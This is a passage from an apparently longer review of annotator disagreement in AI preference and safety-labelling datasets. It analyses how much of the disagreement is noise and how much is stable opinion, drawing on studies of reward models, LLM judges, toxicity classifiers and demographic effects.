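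Repeating a prompt exactly also can't reveal a bias that is the same every time. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o role-play each participant, hold conversations with the four models and rank them. The models were listed in random order, but GPT-4o ranked the first one best in 45% of trials and the last one best in 7%. The human participants chose the model listed first 24% of the time and the one listed last 29%.

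In the memory study, GPT-5.2 picked the same answer on 77.7% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. But after they combined its verdicts from both orders, it agreed with the users' strong preferences only 58% of the time. It would have scored 55% by always choosing the answer written without personal information.

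## Disagreement between annotators in two preference datasets

Each PRISM participant scored replies in their own conversations, so the dataset can't show whether a second person would have preferred the same reply. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 can, because several annotators judged every pair of replies. For each of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs, two crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and two experts either picked the better reply and said whether it was slightly or significantly better, or declared a tie. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field. For each of HelpSteer2's roughly 12,000 pairs, three to five crowdworkers rated the helpfulness of each reply separately from 1 to 5.

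Both datasets originally included only combined answers, and HelpSteer2 also omitted the pairs with the most disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual answers and studied the conflicts. They call preferences diverging if annotators disagreed about which reply was better and at least one had a significant preference. In HelpSteer2, they counted a one-point gap between a person's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

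| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

Weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so two annotators who strongly prefer opposite replies lower it far more than two who prefer the same reply but disagree over whether the preference is slight or significant.

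The shares of diverging pairs are hard to compare because larger groups of annotators are more likely to disagree. If each annotator picks a given reply 80% of the time, three annotators will fail to be unanimous on 48% of pairs, four on 59% and five on 67%. Kappa doesn't have this problem, and it is also lower for MultiPref. However, scoring replies one at a time is a different task from comparing them, which may also affect agreement.

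### What divides annotators

Zhang and colleagues read diverging pairs and inferred from the texts what might have divided the annotators. They built a list of ten causes from 100 pairs per dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

| Cause | What people seem to disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
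|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | What the user is asking for | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether and how to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether the request is acceptable | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the chatbot can do the task | 4% | 4% |
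| Answering or refusing | Whether to help at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | How to decline | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the replies | Whether a reply is wrong, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because annotators can disagree about a pair for several reasons. The samples are small, so the margin of error for the more common reasons is roughly 8 to 14 percentage points. MultiPref includes prompts from a collection of harmful requests, which probably explains why its annotators disagree over safety and refusals much more often than those in the other dataset.

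In one underspecified request in HelpSteer2, the user tells the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In the first reply, the chatbot introduces itself as a robust and scalable server. In the second, it agrees to pretend, shows a PostgreSQL command prompt, and asks what to do next. Someone will prefer the first reply if they think the user wants a description, and the second if they think the user wants to practise typing commands.

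Both annotators can be right, because they interpret the user's message differently. They would probably agree if the user had written "I'll type commands and you show me the output." Their disagreement is evidence of uncertainty about what the user meant and may not involve any difference in values. A majority vote would only select the more common interpretation.

In another example, from MultiPref, a user asks why Latinos are privileged. One reply says that Latinos, like everyone else, can experience both privilege and oppression. The other apologises and says that the assumption is false. Neither answers the question as asked, so Zhang and colleagues class the pair as two refusals. An annotator who thinks a chatbot should challenge prejudice may prefer the second, and one who dislikes being corrected may prefer the first. The disagreement could reflect a lasting difference in values.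 It could also arise because the annotators disliked both replies and found neither much better, or because they interpreted the question differently, some as sincere and others as bait.

A forced choice can also create disagreement between people who would accept either reply. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be given as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. In their study, 20 Malaysians judged whether replies to locally relevant prompts were acceptable, with three people judging three replies to each prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three people accepted two or more replies.

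Chua and colleagues conclude that choosing a single winner hides support for other valid replies. That is true by construction, but the 79% of prompts that met the standard are weak evidence that participants agreed on which replies were valid. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if each person had accepted 65% at random, about 80% of prompts would have met the same standard.

### Is most of the disagreement noise?

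Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator error. They say that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) infer from the same results that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of cases.

Neither figure can be used as an estimate of noise, because the coding has no category for annotators who clicked the wrong button, stopped paying attention or picked at random between two equally good replies. The "errors" category covers only mistakes in the chatbots' replies, such as invented facts. Even if half the disagreements had come from annotators' slips, inattention or random choices, the coders would have had to assign them to some other cause.

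Almost any two chatbot replies differ in length or format, so a plausible cause of disagreement is also easy to find. Showing that verbosity divides people would require coding pairs on which annotators agreed and checking that differences in length were less common or smaller there. Zhang and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

Noise could explain this much disagreement. If all four annotators preferred the same reply and each picked it 86% of the time, as people did on the harder kidney choices, they would still disagree on 45% of pairs. That figure is only roughly comparable to MultiPref's 39%, because MultiPref's annotators could declare ties and Zhang and colleagues excluded pairs with only slight preferences.

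Pairs on which annotators had significant preferences for opposite replies are better evidence of real differences, because people are less likely to disagree strongly when the choice is close. There were 74 such pairs among the 500 MultiPref pairs that Zhang and colleagues set aside for testing. But even in the three-day retest described earlier, users failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences, so some of these conflicts could disappear if the annotators answered again.

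The coding supports the narrower conclusion that most diverging pairs contain some difference over which sensible people could disagree. It does not show whether that difference caused the annotators to disagree. No annotator answered the same pair twice, and Saravanan and colleagues' proof, mentioned earlier, implies that single forced choices could not answer this question, however many people gave them.

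### Experts, crowdworkers and the way people read

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that MultiPref's two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs, which suggests that disagreement does not come mainly from a lack of knowledge. Jha also compared experts with crowdworkers on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties as verdicts, and picked opposite winners on 9.2%.

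Noise alone could produce this many reversals. If all four people preferred the same reply and each picked it 80% of the time, the two groups would name opposite winners on 11% of the pairs where each group agreed internally. A better test would use every pair on which two annotators picked one reply and two picked the other. If expertise made no difference, experts would be on one side and crowdworkers on the other in a third of these splits. Jha does not report the actual share, so the 9.2% shows that the choice of annotators changes many labels, but it does not show that experts and crowdworkers want different things.

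The disagreements mostly cancelled out when averaged. Both groups ranked the six chatbots in MultiPref in the same order, although Jha estimates an 86% chance of at least one change in the ranking with ten equally spaced chatbots. Jha expects reward models to be more sensitive to the choice of annotators because they learn from individual pairs, but did not train one.

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, looked for signs of disagreement in the way people read. They blurred the text of 1,000 prompts with two replies each, and had 300 people uncover the words by moving a mouse over them. Three people judged each pair, and agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha 0.25).

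Annotators who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the replies. They also read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed. This suggests that some disagreements are close calls, since people with firm but opposing tastes should have little reason to hesitate. The slower reading also matches the kidney studies, in which slower answers were less consistent.

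Skimming doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Annotators often skipped the ends of replies, especially of the reply they rejected, but those who agreed and those who disagreed had read almost the same share of the words (58% and 57%). Annotators who reread parts of the text agreed more often. They most often returned to the reply they went on to choose, perhaps to check their decision. These are only correlations, and a difficult text could cause both slow reading and disagreement.

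### Does a clearer question produce more agreement?

Experiments that vary how much annotators know about a request give more direct evidence about ambiguity. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to classify 3,580 prompts from five datasets for testing chatbots. The model judged 76% to be open-ended, 19% subjective and 18% incomplete, with some prompts in more than one category. It judged only 2% to be ambiguous in the strict sense of having two distinct meanings, like "What is a transformer?"

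The researchers then added context in the form of follow-up questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might be that the user has high blood pressure. Three people judged each pair of replies. The agreement score was 100% if all three gave the same verdict, 67% if two did and 33% if all three differed.

| Chatbots compared | No context | Same replies, with context for annotators | New replies, with context for chatbots and annotators |
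|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

The middle column is the fairest test because its replies are the same as those in the first column. Agreement rose in all three comparisons by 3 to 5 points, equivalent to about one pair in eight moving from two matching verdicts to three. None of these increases was statistically significant on its own. The only significant increase was 8.7 points, for Claude and Llama when the chatbots also received the context.

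This small effect may not come entirely from reduced ambiguity. Annotators who saw the context had to start by checking whether each reply met each requirement, and a checklist could raise agreement by itself. A fairer comparison would give the other annotators a checklist too. Most of the disagreement remained even with the context, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that underspecified requests were a factor in only about a fifth of diverging pairs.

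The wording of instructions also affects agreement somewhat. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, even though annotators confirmed that the task was the same. A larger difference appears in *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German texts. Its reviewers used refined criteria and reached an alpha of 0.75, while an earlier study with the original criteria reported 0.32. The two studies may have differed in other ways, so the criteria may not explain the whole difference.

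None of these experiments varied how new a situation was to the annotators. The experts in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, discussed earlier, agreed more on reports about law (kappa 0.50) and science (0.48) than on those about daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35). Daily life is presumably the most familiar of these subjects, so familiarity alone does not produce agreement. Checkable facts seem to help more, though the reports differed in too many ways to be sure.

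### What reward models learn from divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of a Bradley-Terry reward model on each dataset, one using only the majority's choice for each pair and the other using every annotator's answer. The table gives the average probability the models assigned to whichever reply they scored higher, which can't be lower than 0.5.

| Pairs in the test | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all answers | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all answers |
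|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most annotators declared a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Significant preferences for both replies | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The MultiPref model was as confident about pairs on which people disagreed as about pairs on which they agreed. Training on all the answers made it less confident about both kinds of pairs but did not help it distinguish between them. On HelpSteer2, the models were only slightly less confident about pairs on which people disagreed.

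A Bradley-Terry model could in principle assign a probability near 0.5 to a pair that splits people evenly, but for a new pair it has to predict the split from the text. If it has learned that longer, more detailed replies usually win, it may assign a high probability to the longer reply even when the extra length is what divides people. Four or five answers show only roughly whether a pair is divisive, so some pairs in the first row would probably split another group of annotators.

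A language model acting as a judge named a winner about as often when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, in 74% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73% of those with high agreement. Naming a winner when annotators disagree can penalise a chatbot for handling an ambiguous request sensibly. Zhang and colleagues found six divisive prompts in another test set where one chatbot asked the user for clarification, and the judge marked that reply down in five.

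### Rewards with a spread

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. In Zhang and colleagues' main version, each reply's score follows a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation, so the difference between two replies' scores also follows a bell curve. The model treats a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares of each answer match the annotators' answers as closely as possible.

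Suppose two pairs of replies both have an average difference of zero, so a Bradley-Terry model would give 50% for each. Their spreads can still imply very different answers:

| Standard deviation of the difference | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0% |
| 2 | 23% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 23% |

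Most people find the first pair about equally good, while the second produces many strong preferences in both directions.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could detect diverging pairs using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen high-agreement pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. On MultiPref, the ordinary model trained on majority choices scored 0.46 and the distributional model scored 0.62, a gain of 0.16. On HelpSteer2, the same distributional method gained only 0.10, but another version that predicted the full distribution of 1-to-5 scores gained about 0.16 and reached 0.65.

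These gains start from slightly below chance, and even the best model would put about one in three comparisons in the wrong order. That may be accurate enough for choosing which pairs to send to more annotators, but not for deciding which pairs to discard. The bell-curve model gives extra information and still predicted annotators' choices as well as the ordinary models did (66% on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2).

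The strength of the annotators' preferences matters here, but Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that choices between A and B alone cannot determine both the means and the standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves the probability of each choice unchanged. They propose also asking whether each reply passes a low threshold and a high one, such as "acceptable" and "good".

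Suppose the thresholds are at 0 and 1 on the score scale. If 84% of judgements call a reply acceptable and 50% call it good, its scores must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If only 69% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. In their experiments, Fang and colleagues took these labels from other reward models and AI judges, so the standard deviations they learned may not match disagreement between people.

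Even a correctly estimated spread does not reveal whether annotators differ from one another or each change their mind from day to day.

### What adding raters can fix

Another response to disagreement is to ask more people and average their ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much this helps. It is the formula used earlier for averaging survey questions, with raters in place of questions:

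reliability with k raters = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R), where R is the reliability of one rater

Reliability here is the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies. The formula assumes that raters' individual deviations are unrelated to each other.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) applied this kind of analysis to 200 PRISM replies. Some people read the replies and others heard a synthetic voice read them aloud, with about nine raters per reply in each group. When each reply's ratings were averaged across raters, reliability was about 0.80 for audio and 0.74 for text. Solving the formula for a single audio rater gives a reliability of 0.80 / (9 − 8 × 0.80), or about 0.31.

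| Raters | Audio | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The calculation treats every difference between raters as error. Suppose six people in ten give the religious reply to the grieving user 90 points and the secular reply 50, and the other four reverse those scores. The averages are 74 and 66. Adding raters makes the estimates of these averages more precise, and their reliability approaches 1, but the averages describe individual raters no better, and four people in ten still prefer the secular reply.

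The 0.80 also describes ratings of individual replies, and choosing between two replies to the same prompt is harder. When Broukhim and colleagues compared average ratings, readers and listeners preferred the same reply on only 53 of 100 prompts. Hearing a reply may change what people like about it. But some of the reliability probably comes from prompts where both replies were good or both were bad, and that doesn't help anyone decide which reply is better.

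### Preserving variation or writing clearer instructions

Xu, Santosh and Plank argue that preserving human variation should be a goal in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). They want developers to recruit annotators as carefully as survey researchers recruit respondents, and to publish each annotator's answers. When a system must produce one decision, they suggest following courts, which issue a single ruling but also record dissenting opinions.

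They accept that better training and clearer guidelines can reduce real errors, such as misread instructions. But they group ambiguity with subjectivity, as something that developers cannot and should not eliminate. The experiments with added context cast doubt on this grouping. If two people disagree only because they imagine different users, describing the user removes the disagreement without overruling anyone's values. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) therefore handles ambiguity and subjectivity separately, by adding context when individuals are unsure about an item and arranging a discussion when they are sure but disagree.

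Clearer instructions also cost less than hiring more annotators, and they are essential when the developer already knows what it wants. A company that has decided its chatbot must never give dosing advice to children needs annotators who apply that rule, whether or not they like it. But instructions can produce agreement simply by telling people what to prefer. If annotators are told that shorter replies are better, they will disagree less about verbosity, but their labels will hide the fact that many users want more detail.

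Higher agreement is therefore not enough to show that new instructions are better. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the most contested parts of a scoring guide made AI judges agree with one another more often on a set of news summaries, but did not make them agree more with human experts. A comparable check for human annotators would be to ask the users who wrote the prompts which replies they had wanted.

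## Separating slips from stable opinions in toxicity and safety labels

Companies train programs called classifiers to sort online comments into toxic and harmless, using labels from annotators who often disagree. Unlike MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a large public dataset of these labels from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, includes repeats, where the same person labelled the same comment more than once. The dataset covers 1.8 million comments with four to ten annotators each, and about 100,000 of its labels are repeats of this kind. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) used them to estimate how much disagreement would remain if each annotator always gave their usual answer.

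### The usual answer and the flip probability

Gordon and colleagues define a person's primary label as the one they would give most often if they labelled the same comment many times, attentively and without remembering earlier answers. The flip probability is the chance that any one answer differs from the primary label. Someone whose long-run response stability is 82% has a flip probability of 18%.

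With two possible labels, the flip probability f follows from the earlier formula for test-retest agreement. If r is the rate of self-contradiction (100% minus test-retest agreement), then:

r = 2f(1 − f), so f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Few annotators labelled the same comment often enough to estimate their individual f for it. Gordon and colleagues therefore grouped comments into twenty bands by how their annotators had split, and estimated one flip probability per band. In the band that includes six-to-four splits, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a flip probability of about 0.18.

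The next step is to work out which split in primary labels would produce the observed split:

share whose primary label is "toxic" = (observed share − f) / (1 − 2f)

For a comment that 60% of annotators called toxic, this gives 0.423 / 0.647, or about 65%. The table shows how 1,000 labels of this comment would arise.

| Primary label | People | Label it "toxic" | Label it "not toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
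| Toxic | 655 | 539 | 116 |
| Not toxic | 345 | 61 | 284 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |

177 of the labels are flips, but flips in opposite directions partly cancel out, so the adjustment moves the split by only five points. When the minority's share of the labels is smaller than the flip probability, the formula gives a negative share, which the method sets to zero, treating the comment as unanimous.

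Finally, Gordon and colleagues draw ten labels per comment at random from the adjusted split and score a classifier against all of them.

### Why the toxicity score falls

Developers often report a toxicity classifier's performance as ROC AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used earlier for diverging pairs. Here it is the chance that the classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. The best published classifier for the Jigsaw data reached 0.95 when the majority's label was treated as the truth.

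Gordon and colleagues then scored an "oracle", an imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority's label. It would get a perfect 1 by the ordinary method, but it got 0.73 against the adjusted labels. The 0.95 in the headline comparison with 0.73 therefore comes from a different classifier. A real classifier that they tested both ways fell from 0.97 to 0.73.

If 65% of people consider a comment toxic and 35% don't, even an oracle's verdict will contradict at least 35% of them. The oracle agreed with only 49% of the individual "toxic" judgements, because the rest came from people who were outvoted.

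| Task | Measure | Oracle, every label counted as given | Oracle, after adjustment | Average flip probability | Estimated from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.12 | Repeats |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% | 0.05 | Repeats |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% | 0.30 | Matrix decomposition |
| Objects in photographs | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% | 0.11 | Matrix decomposition |
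| Meanings of words in context | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% | 0.10 | Matrix decomposition |

The oracle would score 100% on every task if the majority were always right. It loses nine points on photographs and almost nothing on word meanings, so the assumption that each item has one correct answer fits these tasks much better than it fits toxicity.

For toxicity, removing the estimated flips reduces the oracle's loss by only about an eighth (0.04 of 0.30). If the method's assumptions hold, most of the loss comes from people whose usual answers differ.

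Gordon and colleagues say that no classifier could score higher than the oracle. This is true of accuracy but not of ROC AUC, which also depends on how a classifier ranks comments within the same category. Suppose nobody finds one comment toxic and 40% of people find another toxic. The oracle labels both harmless, so they tie and its ROC AUC is 0.5, while a classifier that scores the second comment higher gets 0.81. The 0.73 is therefore a fair estimate for a platform that must either remove a comment or leave it up, but a platform that only ranks comments for human review could do better.

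### Is the less frequent answer an error?

Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a fact-checker may give different answers because different parts of an article caught their attention, and may find either verdict acceptable. But their method counts only the more frequent answer. It treats a person who says "toxic" 55% of the time the same as one who always does, even though the comment is a close call for the first person.

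The adjustment also assumes that everyone in a band has the same flip probability. The figures for the six-to-four comment would be identical if 31% of people always called it toxic, 11% never did, and 58% tossed a coin. The coin tossers would contradict themselves half the time, giving the same 29% overall, and the share of toxic labels would still be 60% (31% plus half of 58%). Two different people would disagree 48% of the time under either account, so the gap between this rate and the 29% self-contradiction rate would also be the same. Saravanan and colleagues prove that this gap measures persistent disagreement.

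This is the dispute between Converse and Achen again, and here it matters for moderation. If 35% of people have "not toxic" as their usual answer, removing the comment goes against the settled view of a large minority, but if only 11% do and most people have no settled view, removal is much less contentious.

Using one flip probability for a whole band creates another problem, because comments can split annotators equally for different reasons. A band might contain two kinds of comment in equal numbers, both labelled toxic 60% of the time. For the first kind, 60% of people always say "toxic" and 40% always say "not toxic". For the second, everyone wavers and says "toxic" 60% of the time. The average rate of self-contradiction is 24%, so the method estimates that 64% of people have "toxic" as their primary label for every comment. The correct figures are 60% for the first kind and 100% for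 the second. The method underestimates the band's average of 80% and can't identify which comments divide people with settled views.

Gordon and colleagues checked their method on 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same Jigsaw comment at least three times. They took each person's most frequent answer as the true primary label, then tried to recover the results those labels gave, using only one randomly chosen answer per person. The adjustment brought the oracle's accuracy 27% closer to the target and its ROC AUC 36% closer, so most of the error remained. The test is also somewhat lenient, because three answers are too few to identify the usual answer of someone who wavers.

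### Estimating flips without repeats

For datasets in which no annotator labels the same item twice, Gordon and colleagues use singular value decomposition. They arrange the labels in a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each item. The decomposition approximates this table with a few patterns, for example one for strictness about insults and another for strictness about swearing. It then predicts each annotator's labels from how strongly they follow each pattern. Gordon and colleagues use the share of wrong predictions as the flip probability.

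If the model misses a pattern, it counts a sincere opinion as a flip. Gordon and colleagues note that it handles outliers badly, meaning people whose stable views don't match any group's. They reduce this problem by measuring the error on the labels the model learned from, where it is smaller. On the Jigsaw data, the error is 0.16 on those labels and 0.22 on new ones, compared with an estimate of 0.12 from repeated answers.

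For adult content, however, the decomposition gives a flip probability of 0.23, compared with 0.05 from the repeats. Its figure for objects in photographs is also suspiciously high, because it implies that people are almost as inconsistent about what a photograph shows as about whether a comment is toxic. The large adjustment for article credibility, from 49% to 63%, relies entirely on this method and on just 50 articles, so it is weak evidence that much of the disagreement about credibility is noise.

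### Many raters for the same conversations

The deconvolution estimates how many people hold each opinion but not who they are. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides data for studying whether opinions about safety differ between demographic groups. The dataset contains 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters in India and the United States judged 990 of them, with 60 to 70 raters per conversation. Another 123 raters, all Americans and of varied age, gender and race, each judged all of the other 350. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of these raters for poor work, leaving 104.

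Raters of the 350 conversations answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A single "yes" made the rating "unsafe". This rule magnifies slips, because someone who considers a reply safe but wrongly answers "yes" to each question 1% of the time will rate it unsafe 15% of the time.

About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The majority's verdict differed from a safety expert's on 34% of the conversations, and in most of these the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". Each rater normally saw a conversation only once. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to distinguish sincere differences of belief from noise.

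### Dividing the variation

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed these ratings with multilevel models, which estimate the effects of conversations, groups and individual raters together. In simplified form:

tendency to answer "unsafe" = overall average + conversation effect + group effects + rater effect + residual

The conversation effect is how unsafe a conversation seems to raters in general. A group effect is how much stricter a group is on average, and the rater effect is how much stricter a person is than others in the same groups. The residual is what these effects don't explain. Two cut-offs divide the resulting tendency into "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe".

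A model without group effects shows how much variation there is to explain. Its published estimates imply that differences between conversations account for about 32% of the variation, differences in raters' general strictness for 28%, and the residual for 40%. (This treats the published spreads as exponentiated, like the other figures in their table.)

The residual contains both slips and sincere opinions. Suppose a rater is lenient about most things but always objects to jokes about religion. The rater effect records only general leniency, so this person's reaction to a religious joke goes into the residual, along with any accidental clicks.

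Homan and colleagues report that demographics and the phase of data collection together account for 28% of the variation in the model with group effects. That seems too high an estimate for demographics. Including these factors raised the total explained variation only from 59% to 60%, and it did not reduce the spread of the rater effects, which should have shrunk if demographics explained why some people are stricter. The comparison is imperfect because the model with demographics probably left out 44 raters who had not reported their race.

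### Which groups differed?

Neither race nor gender clearly predicted the ratings on its own, but some combinations did. Among White and South Asian raters, women reported unsafe conversations more often than men, while among East Asian raters they did so less often. Younger raters reported more unsafe conversations than older ones. (One passage states the reverse, but the estimates and the discussion agree on this direction.)

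Homan and colleagues also found that the severity of the content affected some groups' ratings more than others'. As experts' assessment of the harm rose from "benign" to "extreme", the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose by 33 percentage points for Indigenous raters, from 20% to 53%, and by 11 points for White raters. Only ten raters identified as Indigenous, a category that combined American Indians, Native Hawaiians and several other peoples, so the size of this difference is very uncertain.

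Homan and colleagues excluded 31 raters after a manual review, which may have hidden some differences. One reason for reviewing a rater was unusually frequent disagreement with the others, but a person with rare but sincere values would also disagree often.

Small groups also differ by chance. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) compared agreement within a group to agreement between that group and everyone else. To test whether chance could explain the results, they shuffled the raters' demographic profiles many times and counted how often random groups produced an equally extreme result. They found systematic differences between groups in both DICES and a set of social media posts.

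### Small effects and large disagreements

The newest analysis, *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covers DICES and two datasets of offensive text, and suggests that demographics explain very little of the disagreement about any one item. No single demographic trait explained more than 1.7% of the variation within items in DICES, or more than 6.2% in any of the three datasets. Two people from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two people from different groups, and overall agreement was 63% to 71%.

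These percentages make group differences look smaller than they are. If shares a and b of two groups call something unsafe, pairs of raters from the same group agree more often than mixed pairs by (a − b)² on average. In one DICES conversation, 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters answered "unsafe". That 34-point difference raises same-group agreement by only 12 points. By the same arithmetic, the 3.1-point gap could reflect a typical difference of 18 points between two equally large groups. Such a difference matters to a developer choosing whom to recruit, even though a person's group poorly predicts their individual answers.

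Wang and colleagues also tested whether language models predict judgements better when given each annotator's demographic profile. With prompting alone, the profiles barely changed the models' accuracy for individuals (58.7% without profiles and at most 58.9% with them). They did improve the models' estimates of the share of all annotators who would find a text offensive, reducing the mean squared error from 0.19 to 0.13. Wang and colleagues attribute this to individual quirks averaging out over many people while systematic differences remain.

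Some of the improvement may come just from varying the profiles. A model that sees only the text should make the same yes-or-no prediction for every annotator, so it estimates the share as 0% or 100%. Giving it different profiles varies its predictions, which makes the average less extreme and so probably more accurate, even if the model misunderstands what the profiles imply. Repeating the test with randomly shuffled profiles would show how much the correct demographics contribute.

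### Why a group difference may not be a difference in values

In the conversation that divided Black and White raters, the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would wait. Homan and colleagues suggest that Black raters were more sensitive to the reference because of the history of racist violence in the United States. Some raters may also have missed the reference and seen only a friendly goodbye. If they would have called the reply unsafe once someone explained the phrase, their answers reflected a lack of knowledge rather than different values. With about 25 people in each group, chance alone would also produce a gap this large in roughly one in fifty conversations on which raters were evenly split.

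Groups can read the instructions differently too. One DICES question asks whether the chatbot engages in or downplays any controversial topic. Some raters might answer "yes" whenever a reply mentions politics, and others only when it takes a side. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) separates how people use a rating scale from how well their ratings track severity. Two raters could rank conversations the same way by severity but draw the line for "unsafe" in different places. Their different thresholds might reflect different tolerance for offensive language, which is a matter of values, or different interpretations of the word "unsafe".

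Asking annotators about their disagreements can distinguish some of these cases. In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators gave identical answers about a comment 34% to 82% of the time, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and marked answers that could both be right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because annotators interpreted the comment differently.

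### People who differ from their group

Some earlier findings of group differences may come from treating one person's labels as if they came from many people. If a few older annotators happen to be strict, their hundreds of labels can look like strong evidence that older people are strict. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed POPQUORN, a dataset in which 262 annotators gave about 50 labels each. When their model included an effect for each annotator, as Homan and colleagues' does, no demographic trait had a clear effect on its own. One interaction with age remained, in which hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more. The model is designed to shrink small effects towards zero, so this result does not rule out modest differences.

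The most commonly recorded traits may also be the wrong ones. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), people labelled harmful posts about US elections. Most associations between demographics and labels were small, and the largest was between political ideology and labelling a post as speculation. Homan and colleagues' models have no term for political views, so any effect of politics would appear as differences between individuals or as residual variation.

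Showing annotators the same sentence several times can separate some personal opinions from noise. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators each rated emojis that several language models had chosen for the same sentences. Individual reactions to particular sentences accounted for 22.9% of the variation and the residual for 32.6%. In a dataset with only one rating per person and item, the two would be indistinguishable. An opinion about one particular choice of emojis would still count as noise. The figures also come from three people rating emojis, so they can't be used to divide the residual in DICES.

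*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a possible successor to the deconvolution, a model that uses annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while preserving systematic disagreement between groups. On synthetic data, it recovered the known correct answers better than traditional methods of combining labels. It could still remove sincere opinions. Background barely predicted inconsistency in PluriHarms, and the model might treat settled views that are unusual for an annotator's group as random clicking.

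## What repeats and a "no preference" option reveal about disagreement

Removing noise while keeping sincere disagreement requires data that distinguish the two. Saravanan and colleagues work out which kinds of answers are enough to do this. They treat each preference query separately and don't assume the Bradley-Terry model or any other model of how people choose.

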